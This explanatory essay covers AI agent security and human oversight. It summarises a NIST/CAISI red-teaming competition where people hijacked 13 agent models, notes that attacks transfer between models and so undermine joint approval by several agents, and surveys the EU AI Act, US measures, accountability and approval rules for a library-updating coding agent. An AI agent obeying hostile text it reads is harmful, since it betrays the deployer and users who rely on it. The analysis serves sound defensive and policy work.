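The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, has helped measure how easily attackers can hijack agents. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model.

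That result is less informative than it sounds, because participants made about 19,000 attempts per model on average, and even a model that resisted 99.99 percent of them would have failed about twice. The contest does show that no company should count on perfect resistance. The large differences between models are more useful to a buyer, especially since more capable models were not always more resistant. The ranking may change as attackers adapt, a problem CAISI also raised in its earlier post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

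Some attacks also worked on several models, and those that succeeded against resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. This casts doubt on the six cyber agencies' suggestion that several agents jointly approve actions of moderate importance. If the agents share a weakness, the same hostile text may deceive them all, so their agreement would be little evidence that an action is safe. Adding a check that doesn't read the text, such as a fixed rule about where data may go, would be safer.

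CAISI has also started work on standards for agents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the project began in January and February with a request for information on securing agents. A separate paper on agents' identities was open for comment until 2 April. OODA Loop's *NIST agentic AI initiative looks to get handle on security* quotes NIST's aim of fostering "industry-led technical standards". NIST can't force companies to follow these standards, but Pillsbury expects they may influence what customers require in contracts and what supervisors demand. For example, a bank's developers might have to follow a voluntary standard because the bank's supervisor expects it.

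### What binding law covers

Of these texts, only the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

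The duty applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring, policing and the safety of power and water supplies, as well as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. A coding agent that updates a library in an ordinary web application isn't one of them. Under the Act's recitals, components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so an agent that only defends a power company's network would probably fall outside the duty too.

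The duty has also been delayed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The law postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

American measures focus on the companies that develop models. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord calling for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

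| Text | Binding? | Does it reach a developer's own coding agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance | No | Yes, as advice to the employer |
| Singapore's framework | No | Yes, as advice to the employer |
| NIST's planned agent standards | No, unless a contract or regulator requires them | Possibly, through the employer |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Yes, from December 2027 | Usually not |
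| White House accord | No | No; it covers the companies that signed |
| California's 2025 act | Yes | No; it covers large model developers |

A developer who turns off all approvals on a personal machine therefore usually breaks none of these rules. General laws on hacking, data protection and negligence still apply if the agent harms someone else, and an employer can forbid the setting. For most coding agents, the employer's policy and the vendor's default matter more than any of the texts in the table.

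### Who answers for harm

IMDA says that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. The six agencies want organisations to assign responsibility clearly in their policies, but don't prescribe who should bear it. Neither text specifies who must pay after an incident, which depends on contracts and general law.

Responsibility should usually start with the deployer, because it chooses the agent's tasks, tools and tokens, as Cline did for its sorting agent. But a deployer can't inspect everything inside a product it buys. Users who had pinned their plugins, for example, had done what they could about the Plugin4Shell flaw, and only the vendors could repair it. Vendors should be responsible for such failures and for unsafe defaults.

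IMDA advises deployers to settle these matters in contracts and to ask vendors for logs of tool use, access keys with limited rights and information about how the vendor handles data. If the vendor refuses, the deployer should look for another product or give the agent less access. A large bank can negotiate such terms, but a volunteer who maintains a small library has to accept the vendor's standard ones, so the vendor's default settings matter even more.

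PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's examples, divides responsibility for a report-writing tool among the project owner, a risk team, the developers and the employees who review the drafts. This works because each group controls its own part. It would be unfair to blame an employee for one bad approval among 200 in a day if the employee had only seconds to decide and no choice about the system. The manager who set up the approval process should be held responsible for that mistake, but employees should be held responsible if they ignore a clear warning or switch off a required safeguard.

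### The library update under two approaches

Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at code written by the model. This limit and the six agencies' guidance give very different results for the agent that updates a library. The table assumes that the application is low-risk and the agent works on an isolated machine without valuable credentials.

| Step | Limit on code the model writes and runs | Six agencies' guidance |
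|---|---|---|
| Read the release notes and choose a version | Alone | Alone |
| Download the library | Alone | Alone from a source the company has approved; otherwise a person decides |
| Install it and run the existing tests | Alone | Alone |
| Scan it for known flaws | Alone | Alone |
| Rewrite the application's code and run it | Not allowed without a person | Alone |
| Open a draft pull request | Alone | Alone |
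| Merge the change or publish a release | Alone, if the developer has supplied a tool for it | A person decides |

The first column applies only the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' table. They would presumably also want a person to control the last step, since they ask for meaningful human oversight in general. But their line seems to be in the wrong place for this job. It would let the agent run strangers' code but not a small repair it wrote itself, although the strangers' code is usually more dangerous. Under their narrower definition, the agent could run both if the isolated machine counts as a predefined constraint.

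The agencies' approach fits the job better because it depends on what an action can affect. It also requires more work, because someone must approve the download sources, maintain the isolated machine and review each merge. If the same library belonged to a payment system, a strict reading of the agencies' advice on low-risk tasks would rule out the whole job. A company could reasonably depart from that advice by letting the agent prepare the update without access to payment data or live systems, and having an engineer who knows the payment system decide whether to merge it.
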